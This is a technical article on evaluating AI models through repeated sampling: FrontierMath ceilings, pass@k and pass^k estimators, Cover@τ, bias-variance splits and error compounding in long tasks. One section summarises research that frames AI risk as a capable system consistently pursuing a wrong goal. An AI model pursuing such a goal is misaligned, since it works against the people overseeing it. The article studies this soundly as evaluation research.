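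As a check, Epoch AI randomly picked ten of the 125 problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. GPT-5 solved none of them. For a single problem, 100 failures in a row make a success rate above 3% unlikely, but a problem with a 1% success rate would still go unsolved 37% of the time. Ten problems is also a small sample. If GPT-5 would have solved 31 of the 125 with 100 more attempts at each, a random ten would have missed all 31 about one time in twenty. Epoch AI claimed only that the check ruled out a "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 would solve with another hundred attempts.

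The test conditions affected the starting score. In an earlier run, Epoch AI had limited GPT-5 to 100,000 tokens per problem. The model scored 25% and exceeded the limit on 3% of the problems. With ten times the budget, it scored 29% and never ran out of tokens. Solving every problem on which it had previously run out would explain only 3 of the 4 extra points. The rest may be luck, or the model may have worked differently when it had more room. Epoch AI had also intended to use GPT-5's "high" reasoning setting, but because of a bug the runs used "medium", which scores about 2 points lower under the usual budget. The ceiling at the high setting might be a few points higher.

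Epoch AI then added every other FrontierMath run it had, including 16 by ChatGPT Agent, 20 by o4-mini and 52 by a variety of models. Together with GPT-5's 32 runs, these solved 165 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5 solved only one that no other model solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other model did, but it was the only system with web search, so these may reflect a difference in tools more than in mathematical ability.

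The estimated cap of 70% comes from adding likely future gains to the 57%. ChatGPT Agent had risen from 27% in one run to 49% in 16 runs, and its trend suggested another 6 points. GPT-5 might add 1 more. Epoch AI had no trend to extend for the remaining models, so it assumed they would add the same 6 points as ChatGPT Agent, which makes nearly half of the 13 added points a guess. It also assumed that no two of these gains would involve the same problem, so the total is deliberately generous. The cap is for a pool of systems with different tools, so it isn't the capability ceiling of any one of them.

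### What later scores add

Epoch AI suggested that a later model would be more reliable if it improved only on the 57% of these problems that some model had already solved, but would have new capabilities if it solved many of the others.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on the same three tiers, before the correction. The announcement doesn't split the gain between previously solved and newly solved problems, but the totals narrow the possibilities. A score of 50% is about 145 problems, 60 more than GPT-5 solved in an average run. GPT-5 had solved 134 at least once in its 32 runs, so at least 11 of GPT-5.4 Pro's successes were on problems that GPT-5 had never solved. But all 145 could be among the 165 problems already solved in the pooled runs, which include other models. If problems solved only by those models count as already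 solved, the whole gain could have come from reliability.

Leaked answers may also have affected the scores. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI withholds, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Even a full list of newly solved problems could include some that the older model could already solve occasionally. If GPT-5 had a 1% success rate on a problem, there would be a 72% chance that it failed in all 32 runs. If a later model solved that problem every time, this would count as a new capability.

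The audit affects the estimated ceiling more than the newer model does. Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, including the ten public ones, and removed 5 more. In October 2025 it had allowed for errors in only 10%. If all 128 had been impossible to pass, the highest attainable score would have been about 57%, which is also the share that the pooled runs had solved. The match is probably a coincidence, since not every error makes a problem impossible. Counting how many of the 165 solved problems needed correction would show whether it is. But models may have been much closer to the attainable success rate than the 70% estimate suggested. GPT-5 may have answered some of the ten hard problems correctly a hundred times and scored zero because the answer key was wrong.

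Repeated sampling can't distinguish tasks that are beyond a system from tasks that are beyond everyone, because the system's success rate is zero on both. Scores on the corrected problems also aren't comparable with the old curve, because a model may score higher on the new set due to the repairs without being any better at mathematics.

### Two populations that look alike after 32 attempts

Even with sound tasks and a perfect grader, a curve that is flattening at 32 attempts doesn't determine the ceiling. In one very large hypothetical benchmark, 40% of the tasks are impossible for the system, and the success rates on the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a second, equally hypothetical and also very large, no task is impossible, and the success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.15 and 0.35. With these parameters, the distribution puts most tasks near 0 or 1, and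 about 37% of the tasks in this second benchmark have a success rate below 1%.

For the benchmark with impossible tasks, pass@k = 0.6 × k/(k + 1). For the other benchmark, the failure rate after k attempts is the product of the first k factors in (0.35/0.5) × (1.35/1.5) × (2.35/2.5) × ...

| Attempts | 40% of tasks impossible | No task impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 48.0% | 43.3% |
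| 32 | 58.2% | 58.6% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 65.1% |
| 1,000 | 59.9% | 75.3% |
| 10,000 | 60.0% | 82.5% |

An evaluator who looked only at pass@1 and pass@32 could not tell the two benchmarks apart, even though their scores differ by more than 22 points after 10,000 attempts. The evaluator could distinguish them using the complete results, because the system passes all 32 attempts on 8.5% of tasks in the benchmark with no impossible tasks and on only 1.8% in the other.

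Other pairs look identical even in the complete results. Suppose an evaluator makes only two attempts at each task. On one benchmark, half of the tasks are impossible and the system has a 60% success rate on the rest. On another, it has a 15% success rate on four fifths of the tasks and 90% on the remaining fifth. On both, the system succeeds twice on 18% of tasks, once on 24% and never on 58%. Testing more tasks would not help the evaluator tell the benchmarks apart, even though pass@10 is 50% on the first and 84% on the second. A third attempt at each task would reveal a difference, since the system passes all three on 10.8% of tasks on the first benchmark and 14.9% on the second.

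Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that this happens with any number of attempts. Making n attempts at each of many tasks reveals only the averages of p, p², p³, …, pⁿ across tasks, and calculating pass@k requires the averages up to pᵏ. So for every k above n, two sets of tasks can give exactly the same results over n attempts but have different pass@k. Testing more tasks makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise, but estimating higher ones requires more attempts per task.

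In practice, this matters much more in some cases than in others. Singh and Singh used public data in which two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem. They calculated the full range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts consistent with the results of only 16 or 64 attempts per problem. They assumed an unlimited supply of similar problems, so the ranges don't include ordinary sampling error.

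| Benchmark and model | Still unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range allowed by 16 attempts | Range allowed by 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the smaller model's range on MATH, a set of competition problems, runs from almost no problems unsolved to a sixth unsolved. With 64 attempts, all four ranges are narrow, but Singh and Singh warn against treating 64 as a safe number. When they changed only the easy problems in a simulated test, the width of the range at 64 attempts still varied enormously. With only 100 to 150 problems in a benchmark, sampling error can also easily be larger than the narrow ranges in the last column.

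### Forecasting from a few attempts

To predict pass@k for more attempts than they have made, evaluators need an assumption about how p varies between tasks. The simplest method is to plot pass@k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often goes wrong. The fitting method assumes that the points are independent, but they all come from the same attempts, and some are much noisier than others. A straight line on these scales is also a power law, which describes the curve only at large k, and the part that evaluators can measure may have a different slope. In their tests, the lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

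Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the tasks' success rates into bins and fitted a distribution to them. Kazdan and colleagues found that this put too much weight on very hard tasks and so made forecasts of pass@k too low. They fit a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts, and calculate pass@k from it. They also give harder tasks more attempts, because knowing whether the system passes an easy task 25% or 75% of the time hardly affects a forecast for 1,000 attempts. Their program always chooses the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts.

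They tested the forecasts on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests that already had 10,000 attempts per item. Their method came closest to the true curve across the models and datasets. Singh and Singh later tried the same kind of fit with 64 attempts per problem. It predicted that the smaller Llama model would leave 8.7% of MATH problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with an estimate of 6.6% from the full data. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the prediction was too optimistic by a factor of about 200. The model solved all but one of those problems at least a fifth of the time and the last one only 13 times in 10,000, and a smooth distribution can't account for such an outlier.

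A beta distribution is a poor choice for estimating a ceiling, even if it is accurate for other purposes. It gives no task a success rate of exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Suppose an evaluator makes two attempts at each task on the benchmark where 40% of tasks are impossible. A beta distribution can fit the results perfectly and still predict a pass@10,000 of about 94%, when the true value is 60%. Adding a separate group of impossible tasks to the model would allow a ceiling below 100%, but the estimated size of that group would again depend on the shape assumed for the other tasks. In the CodeContests data, 87 of the 140 problems remained unsolved after 10,000 attempts each, and no choice of distribution can show how many of them are impossible.

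An evaluator who only wants to know which tasks a system can solve at all doesn't need a forecast. Meir and colleagues prove that the best use of a fixed number of independent attempts is to try each unsolved task once, drop the ones the system solves, and repeat. Retrying one task until the system solves it can use up all the attempts if that task is beyond the system's ability.

### When a pass isn't a solution

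With four options per question, random guessing has a pass@32 of 99.99%. Longer answers are harder to guess, but guessing still succeeds more often as the number of attempts grows. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a guesser passes 3% of the questions in 32 attempts and 63% in 1,000.

Epoch AI replies that FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so a blind guess has practically no chance of being right. Where guessing is easy, evaluators can require a success rate well above the guessing rate to count a task as solved. Researchers call the share of tasks that pass such a threshold Cover@τ.

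Wrong reasoning that leads to the right answer is harder to exclude. FrontierMath grades only the final answer, which a model submits as a short program. A model could work out a few small cases by computer, spot a pattern and submit the formula without knowing why it holds. This is far from a blind guess and is sometimes good mathematics, but it doesn't show that the model could prove the result.

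Repeated sampling magnifies the problem because it needs only one success. If a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in 1% of its attempts at some tasks, this adds 1 point to its average single-run score on those tasks and 63 points to its pass@100. Epoch AI argued that a model that can produce the right ideas once will probably learn to produce them reliably, but this applies only if the success came from the right ideas. The remedy is to read the successful attempts, starting with tasks that the system passed only once or twice, which are usually few enough for an expert to check them all. If the question is only whether the system can give correct answers, the reasoning matters less.

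Graders that make mistakes cause similar trouble. Let f be the chance that the grader accepts a wrong answer and r the chance that it rejects a right one. An attempt then passes with probability

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

On an impossible task this is f. If f is 1% and the grader's mistakes are independent, an impossible task has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. On the benchmark where 40% of the tasks are impossible, that would raise pass@100 from 59% to about 85% and hide the 60% ceiling. A real test suite tends to be wrong in the same way each time, so f may be zero on most tasks and very high on a few. Those few will pass almost immediately, and the only way to catch them is to check a sample of passes by hand.

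Rejecting correct answers does less harm if it happens at random. A task with p = 10% and r = 20% behaves like one with p = 8%, so the curve rises more slowly to the same limit. A grader that rejects every correct answer to a task lowers the limit itself. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch AI found such a fault in January 2026, in the grader for one of the harder FrontierMath problems, outside the three tiers in the study. When Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, it found that several models had solved the problem, including GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5 Pro.

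### Picking the right attempt

GPT-5 scores 46% on FrontierMath when a problem counts as solved if any of 32 answers matches the answer key. A user without the key who accepts the first answer gets 29% of the problems right, and 31 more answers don't help unless the user has some way to choose among them.

Kazdan and colleagues note that where nobody can verify the answers, repeated sampling has to be combined with something like majority voting. With voting, the ceiling is the share of tasks on which the correct answer is the model's most common one, which can be far below the limit of pass@k. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time, with its other responses spread over many different wrong answers. Its pass@32 on that question is 99.9%, but as the number of votes grows, the most common wrong answer becomes almost certain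 to win.

Pass@k therefore overstates what a user can get from a system when nobody can check its answers in time, as with a medical opinion or a market forecast. It is a fairer measure for formal proofs and well-tested programs, which a computer can check. Developers can also use a grader during training to make a model's occasional successes more frequent, although researchers disagree about whether such training raises the ceiling. For someone who can neither check the answers nor retrain the model, pass^k is more useful because it measures the chance that all k attempts succeed.

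## Measuring consistency across repeated runs

A company that lets an AI agent change customers' bookings needs it to succeed with every customer, and one success in several attempts is little help. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents handle retail and airline requests from simulated customers, introduced pass^k for such cases. If a system passes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts succeed with probability p^k, and pass^k is the average over tasks:

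pass^k = E[p^k]

As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks that the system never fails, while pass@k rises towards the share that it ever passes.

### Eight successes in ten runs

With c successes in n runs of a task, the standard estimate of pass^k is

C(c, k)/C(n, k)

This is the fraction of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, for example, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no failure, which gives 46.7%. The obvious alternative, (c/n)^k, gives higher values:

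| k | C(8, k)/C(10, k) | (8/10)^k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 32.8% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% |

The alternative, (c/n)^8, is too high on average. Suppose the system's true success rate on the task is 80%, so its true pass^8 is 16.8%. If an evaluator repeated the ten runs many times, (c/n)^8 would average 28.7%, while the standard estimate would average the true 16.8%.

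But the standard estimate is right only on average. In this example it is 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after seven or fewer. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use the same case of 8 successes in 10 and interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. For a single task, about 17% is a better guess. In their test of a customer-support agent, with 16 runs per case, pass^8 for checking a refund ranged from 23% to 50% depending on the simulated customer's personality, which is the difference between 14 successes and 15. Evaluators can avoid such swings by averaging over many tasks and keeping k well below n.

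### Variation within tasks and between tasks

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the chance that k attempts at a task include both a pass and a failure. If the system passes each attempt with probability p, the gap equals 1 − (1 − p)^k − p^k, which is zero if the system always passes or always fails. For three attempts it simplifies to 3p(1 − p).

The same quantity, p(1 − p), appears when statisticians split the variance of the results. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, pick a task at random and run it once. If the average success rate is S, the variance of the outcome is S(1 − S), and

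S(1 − S) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

This is because E[p(1 − p)] = S − E[p²] and Var(p) = E[p²] − S², which sum to S − S². E[p(1 − p)] is the variation within tasks, or how much the results change when the system repeats the same task. Var(p) is the variation between tasks, which is large when the system succeeds much more often on some tasks than on others.

The two systems that average 50% each have a total variance of 0.25. The variance is entirely between tasks for the system that always passes the same half of them, and entirely within tasks for the system with a 50% chance of passing each one.

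The within-task part is one third of the gap between pass@3 and pass^3, so evaluators who publish both scores have measured it. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 323 tasks in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and a meeting planner. In a typical task, the agent has to find all the songs in a user's favourites that have become unavailable and add them to a playlist. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. Kimi-K3 had a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%, and GPT-5.5 had 83.0% and 57.6%.

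Kimi-K3 passed 190 tasks on all three attempts, 93 on one or two, and 40 on none. The within-task variance is (0.876 − 0.588)/3 = 0.096, where 0.876 is the share of tasks passed at least once and 0.588 is the share passed every time. The model's average success rate was 73.8%, so the total variance is 0.738 × 0.262 = 0.193, and about half of it is within tasks. Of the model's 254 failed attempts, 134 were on tasks it passed on another attempt. If the passes were genuine, at least 53% of its failures were execution errors. The other 120 failures could come from limits in the model's ability or from bad luck on all three attempts.

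Two systems with similar average scores can differ considerably in consistency. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks: answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising programs. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 34.9% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 31.6%, a difference within the margin of error. But Opus passed 22.9% of the tasks all three times, compared with 14.4% for Sonnet.

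### How many runs are enough

One run per task can't separate the within-task and between-task parts of the variance, because any mixture of them could produce the same results. Two runs per task are enough to estimate the within-task part across a whole benchmark, as half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. If they disagree on 25% of 300 tasks, the estimate is 0.125, with a standard error of about 0.013. With more runs, using the observed success rate c/n in place of the true rate p in p(1 − p) makes the estimate too low by a factor of (n − 1)/n, so multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects it.

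Measuring consistency on a single task takes far more runs than measuring it across a whole set of tasks. If a system has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, the standard error of its measured success rate is 22 percentage points after 5 runs, 9 after 30 and 5 after 100. Three to five runs per task can therefore be enough to estimate how much of a system's failure is intermittent, but not to identify reliably which tasks it fails intermittently.

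*VitaBench* (2025), a test of agents on everyday services, chose its number of runs by experiment. It started with 32 runs and measured how far the average of any k of them, for k up to 20, was from the average of all 32. This method is sensible for small k but underestimates the error for larger k, because the two averages share many runs. At k = 20, it gives only three eighths of the true mean squared error.

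### A ceiling at a chosen reliability

With enough attempts, pass@k gives almost full credit even for tasks that the system rarely passes. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) proposes Cover@τ instead, which is the share of tasks that the system passes with probability at least τ. An evaluator can then report the system's ceiling at a given level of reliability, such as "this system can do 60% of the tasks at least four times in five".

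For the system that always passes the same half of the tasks, Cover@τ is 50% at every threshold above zero. For the one with a 50% chance on each task, it is 100% up to τ = 0.5 and zero above that. The area under both curves is 0.5, because the area under a Cover@τ curve always equals the single-run success rate. Pass@k is also an average of the curve, but with weights that favour low thresholds:

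pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

At k = 32, nearly 97% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.1. (Replacing 1 − τ with τ in the weights gives pass^k, which puts the same share on thresholds above 0.9.)

Dragoi and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with several methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. These are the results for two of the methods on automatically generated integration problems:

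| Training method | Single-run success rate | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |

GRPO has the higher average, so it is slightly better for someone who will ask each question only once. It also solves more problems in at least a fifth of the attempts at each one. KL-Cov solves more problems in at least four-fifths of the attempts, so it is the better choice for someone who needs the same problem solved correctly repeatedly.

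Cover@τ needs many runs per task because it depends on each task's success rate. With five runs and a threshold of 0.8, a task counts if at least four runs pass. A task with a true success rate of 50% would then count 19% of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 80% would not count 26% of the time. With 30 runs, the 50% task would count less than once in a thousand times, but tasks very close to the threshold remain hard to classify.

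### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Accuracy on most benchmarks has risen quickly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at whether reliability has risen with it. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 airline tasks.) Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in all:

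| Dimension | How they tested it | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Five runs of each task | Outcomes vary for every model, including the newest |
| Robustness | Five rewordings of each task, renamed data fields, simulated tool faults | Most models cope with faults and new formats, but many are sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asking agents how confident they are | Confidence matches accuracy better than it used to, but on GAIA it is no better at separating successes from failures |
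| Safety | An AI judge looking for broken rules | Newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability rose less than their accuracy.

That overall score measures more than success and failure. It averages the three dimensions other than safety, and its consistency component also checks whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order and uses similar resources on each run. An agent that always reached the right answer by different routes would lose points. An auditor may care about this variation, but it doesn't help determine whether a failure was an execution error.

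Outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² across tasks, where p̂ is the measured success rate. This equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), so it falls as within-task variance rises. A system that always gets the same result scores 1, even if it fails every task. A system with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but with only five runs per task it would average 0.2, because p̂ varies around one half by chance. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Part of the difference may also arise because weaker models fail many tasks on every run, and the measure counts those tasks as perfectly consistent.

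The conclusion that agents remain inconsistent seems sound, and the three-attempt results from E-Bench and SWE Atlas agree with it. The claim about the trend is weaker because it depends on two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks, and one harness for each. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the randomness in word choice. Their runs still varied because of small numerical differences in the hardware, but a user with ordinary settings may see more or less variation.

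### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied a similar split to a question about AI risk. One common worry is that a very capable AI system will pursue a wrong goal consistently. Another possibility is that it will fail like a "hot mess", doing different and pointless things each time. They measure the balance by dividing a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts:

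error = bias² + variance

They call variance's share of the total error-incoherence. For a test that a program passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence across many tests is then

E[p(1 − p)]/(1 − S)

which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would turn into a pass on a fresh attempt. For Kimi-K3 on E-Bench, it is 0.096/0.262, or about 37%.

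Hägele and colleagues applied this pass-or-fail version to each test that checks a program in the coding benchmark SWE-bench. For multiple-choice questions they used a related formula, in which bias means favouring a particular wrong answer. They collected at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025. In a check with 100 samples, the averages over all questions settled after around 30 samples, though the values for single questions didn't necessarily.

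The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly because models spend longer on harder questions, but even among answers to the same question, the longer half was more incoherent and about equally accurate. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy, and the Llama 3 models didn't follow it on one of the two benchmarks.

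Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number without changing the bias.

Error-incoherence differs from the share of failures that are execution errors, though the two are easy to confuse. If a system has a 50% chance of passing each task, all of its failures are execution errors, but its error-incoherence is only 50%. When a system improves from never passing a hard task to passing it one time in ten, its error-incoherence on that task rises from 0% to 10%. Bias also doesn't imply a wrong goal, because a model that doesn't know a fact can give the same wrong answer every time.

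### When the same failure happens every time

Failing a task every time doesn't prove that a system can't do it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a good reason for not drawing that conclusion. Its 97 tasks come from industrial quality control, where an analyst has to check that the data are sound before using them. If a measuring gauge is too imprecise, for example, the correct response is to stop. Thirteen models had three attempts at each task. Pass@3, the share of tasks a model solved at least once, ranged from 23% to 37%, and pass^3, the share it solved all three times, ranged from 10% to 29%. Every model therefore failed at least 63% of the tasks on all three attempts.

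The models made most of their errors when a check failed. They took the right action at 92% of the decisions where they should continue, but at only 19% of the matching decisions where they should stop or change course. In 174 of the errors, the agent had correctly reported the failed check before running the analysis that the check ruled out, which suggests that those errors did not come from an inability to interpret the checks.

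Peng and colleagues then changed the instructions to say that a justified stop counts as completing the task, and that carrying on with invalid data earns no credit. GPT-6 Astra went from 23% to 79% correct where it should stop or change course. Some of this change was indiscriminate, because its accuracy also fell from 82% to 67% where it should continue. To test for that, they paired tasks so that the same decision called for continuing in one version and stopping in the other, which meant that an agent that always stopped would get no pair entirely right. In a follow-up with 16 such pairs, the average number that Astra got right in both versions rose from 2.3 to 10.0.

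Astra's original failures may still count as capability limits under the original instructions, but they are weak evidence of what it can do under better ones.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show why trying one change of instructions isn't enough to establish that a model can't do something. Giving the model permission to stop made no difference across the 97 tasks. But in the follow-up, a version of the instructions that stated the rule for each check raised its accuracy at the stopping decisions from 19% to 44%, with almost no loss elsewhere. An evaluator who had tried only the permission would have seen consistent failures with and without it, and could have mistaken them for a limit on the model's ability.

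Strict grading also accounts for some of the repeated failures. The benchmark's grading program counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's report leaves it out. In a sample that experts reviewed, the program marked 17% of the stopping decisions correct, while the experts accepted 50%.

### When the failures vary

Intermittent failures are better evidence, because a genuine pass proves that the system can do the task. But something outside the system may cause the variation. A website may be down during one run, or a simulated customer may be more difficult in another. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' runs, an anxious customer, played by GPT-5-mini, asked for so many clarifications that the agent used up all 15 steps before finishing a payment. In 16 later runs with GPT-5.2 as the customer, the same agent completed the payment every time. This suggests that the simulated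 customer caused the earlier failure, although a single failed run is weak evidence.

AI graders also add variation. In SWE Atlas, an AI judge checks an average of about ten requirements for each answer about code, and the answer must meet all of them. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of the requirements at random, a perfect answer with ten requirements would fail 18% of the time. Evaluators can detect variation in the judge by grading the same answer several times. To rule out the environment as a source of variation, they can replay the same recorded responses from websites and tools in every run, or restore the same database. If the variation then disappears, the system was probably not its source.

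### Changing the wording and the details

Rewording a task without changing its meaning helps to distinguish a misread instruction from a limit. Suppose an evaluator writes five versions of a task and runs each four times:

| Passes out of four, by version | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | A limit, or some other problem that all five versions share |
| 0, 4, 4, 3, 4 | The system misreads the first version |
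| 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 | Execution errors |

The evaluator has to look at each task separately. Rabanser and colleagues measure sensitivity to wording by dividing accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, and they cap the ratio at 1. If rewording led the system to pass ten tasks it had failed and fail ten it had passed, the ratio would be 1 and the system would appear unaffected by wording.

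Evaluators should also distinguish new wording from new information. Peng and colleagues told the agents that they were allowed to stop, information that was missing from the original instructions. When they reworded this permission, the results were nearly the same, which suggests that Astra responded to the information rather than to the particular wording.

When a misreading is the suspected cause of failure, testing more versions of the task is more useful than repeating the same version. If a system fails all 20 runs spread over five versions, it might still succeed on up to 45% of all possible versions (at 95% confidence). If it fails 20 versions once each, it would succeed reliably on at most about 14%.

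Changing surface details, such as names, numbers or the order of a list, can reveal a fixed habit. Suppose an agent always books the first meeting room it finds, and the right room is third of five. It will fail every time, and rewording the request won't help. If the evaluator shuffles the list before each run, the agent will pass about one time in five, so it will look as if it can do the task but sometimes makes mistakes. Sorting the runs by the position of the right room shows that the agent passes whenever that room comes first and fails otherwise.

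## How small errors accumulate in long tasks

An agent can be good at every step of a long task and still fail the whole task almost every time, because a single mistake can spoil the result. Long tasks can therefore make execution errors look like capability limits. Under a few assumptions, an evaluator can calculate how quickly the success rate should fall as tasks get longer. Any difference between that prediction and the real results is a clue to why the agent fails.

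### From one step to a thousand

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability s. If any mistake ruins the task, the agent has to get the first step right, then the second, and so on, so its chance of success is sⁿ. To find the length at which success falls to half, set sⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln s

At 99% accuracy this is −0.693/−0.01005, or about 69 steps. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length at which success falls to 80%.

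| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until it falls to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, even though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 10 disks takes 1,023 moves. A model that gets 99.99% of its moves right has a 90% chance of finishing without an error. With 15 disks there are 32,767 moves and the chance drops to 4%, although no single move is any harder. The 20-disk puzzle takes about a million moves, so a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing without an error. The MAKER system solved that puzzle by using voting to reduce errors on each move. If a model answers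 wrongly 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of seven answers is wrong only about once in 3 million moves, which gives a 70% chance of completing the whole puzzle.

An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time. There is about an 81% chance that 32 attempts would all fail, which would look like a capability limit.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that a mistake on one step doesn't affect the others, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The first assumption matters more than it seems to. Here are three agents that each average 99% accuracy over the steps of a 100-step task:

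| Accuracy on each step | Task success |
| --- | --- |
| 99% on every step | 37% |
| 50% on two steps, 100% on the rest | 25% |
| 0% on one step, 100% on the rest | 0% |

The agent that always fails one step has a capability limit, while the other two make execution errors. Average step accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

Agents can complete longer tasks if they repair their mistakes. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step notices and fixes nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

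### Adding numbers from a list

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how models behave over many steps in a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, the total goes from 0 to 40 to 25. The words supply the plan and the list supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

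Sinha and colleagues call this ability "execution". An execution failure can still be a capability limit, because a model that never gets through 50 turns can't do the 50-turn task under those conditions, even if it has a complete and correct plan.

They first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to fall that far. Falling that far in 15 turns implies an average of at most about 95.5% per turn, so Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have dropped after the start.

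To confirm this, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't count again on every later turn. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, even though the smaller ones were also nearly perfect on the first turn.

### How earlier mistakes cause later ones

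One possible reason for the decline is that models handle long inputs less well. Another is that a model's own mistakes remain in the text it reads before each answer, and the model continues the pattern. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

The Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Much larger models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history but still did worse when the history contained errors.

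When a model conditions on its own errors, the steps of a task are not independent. A chance mistake early in a run can lead to more mistakes, and a second run without that mistake may go much further. The failures will look consistent within each run but differ between runs.

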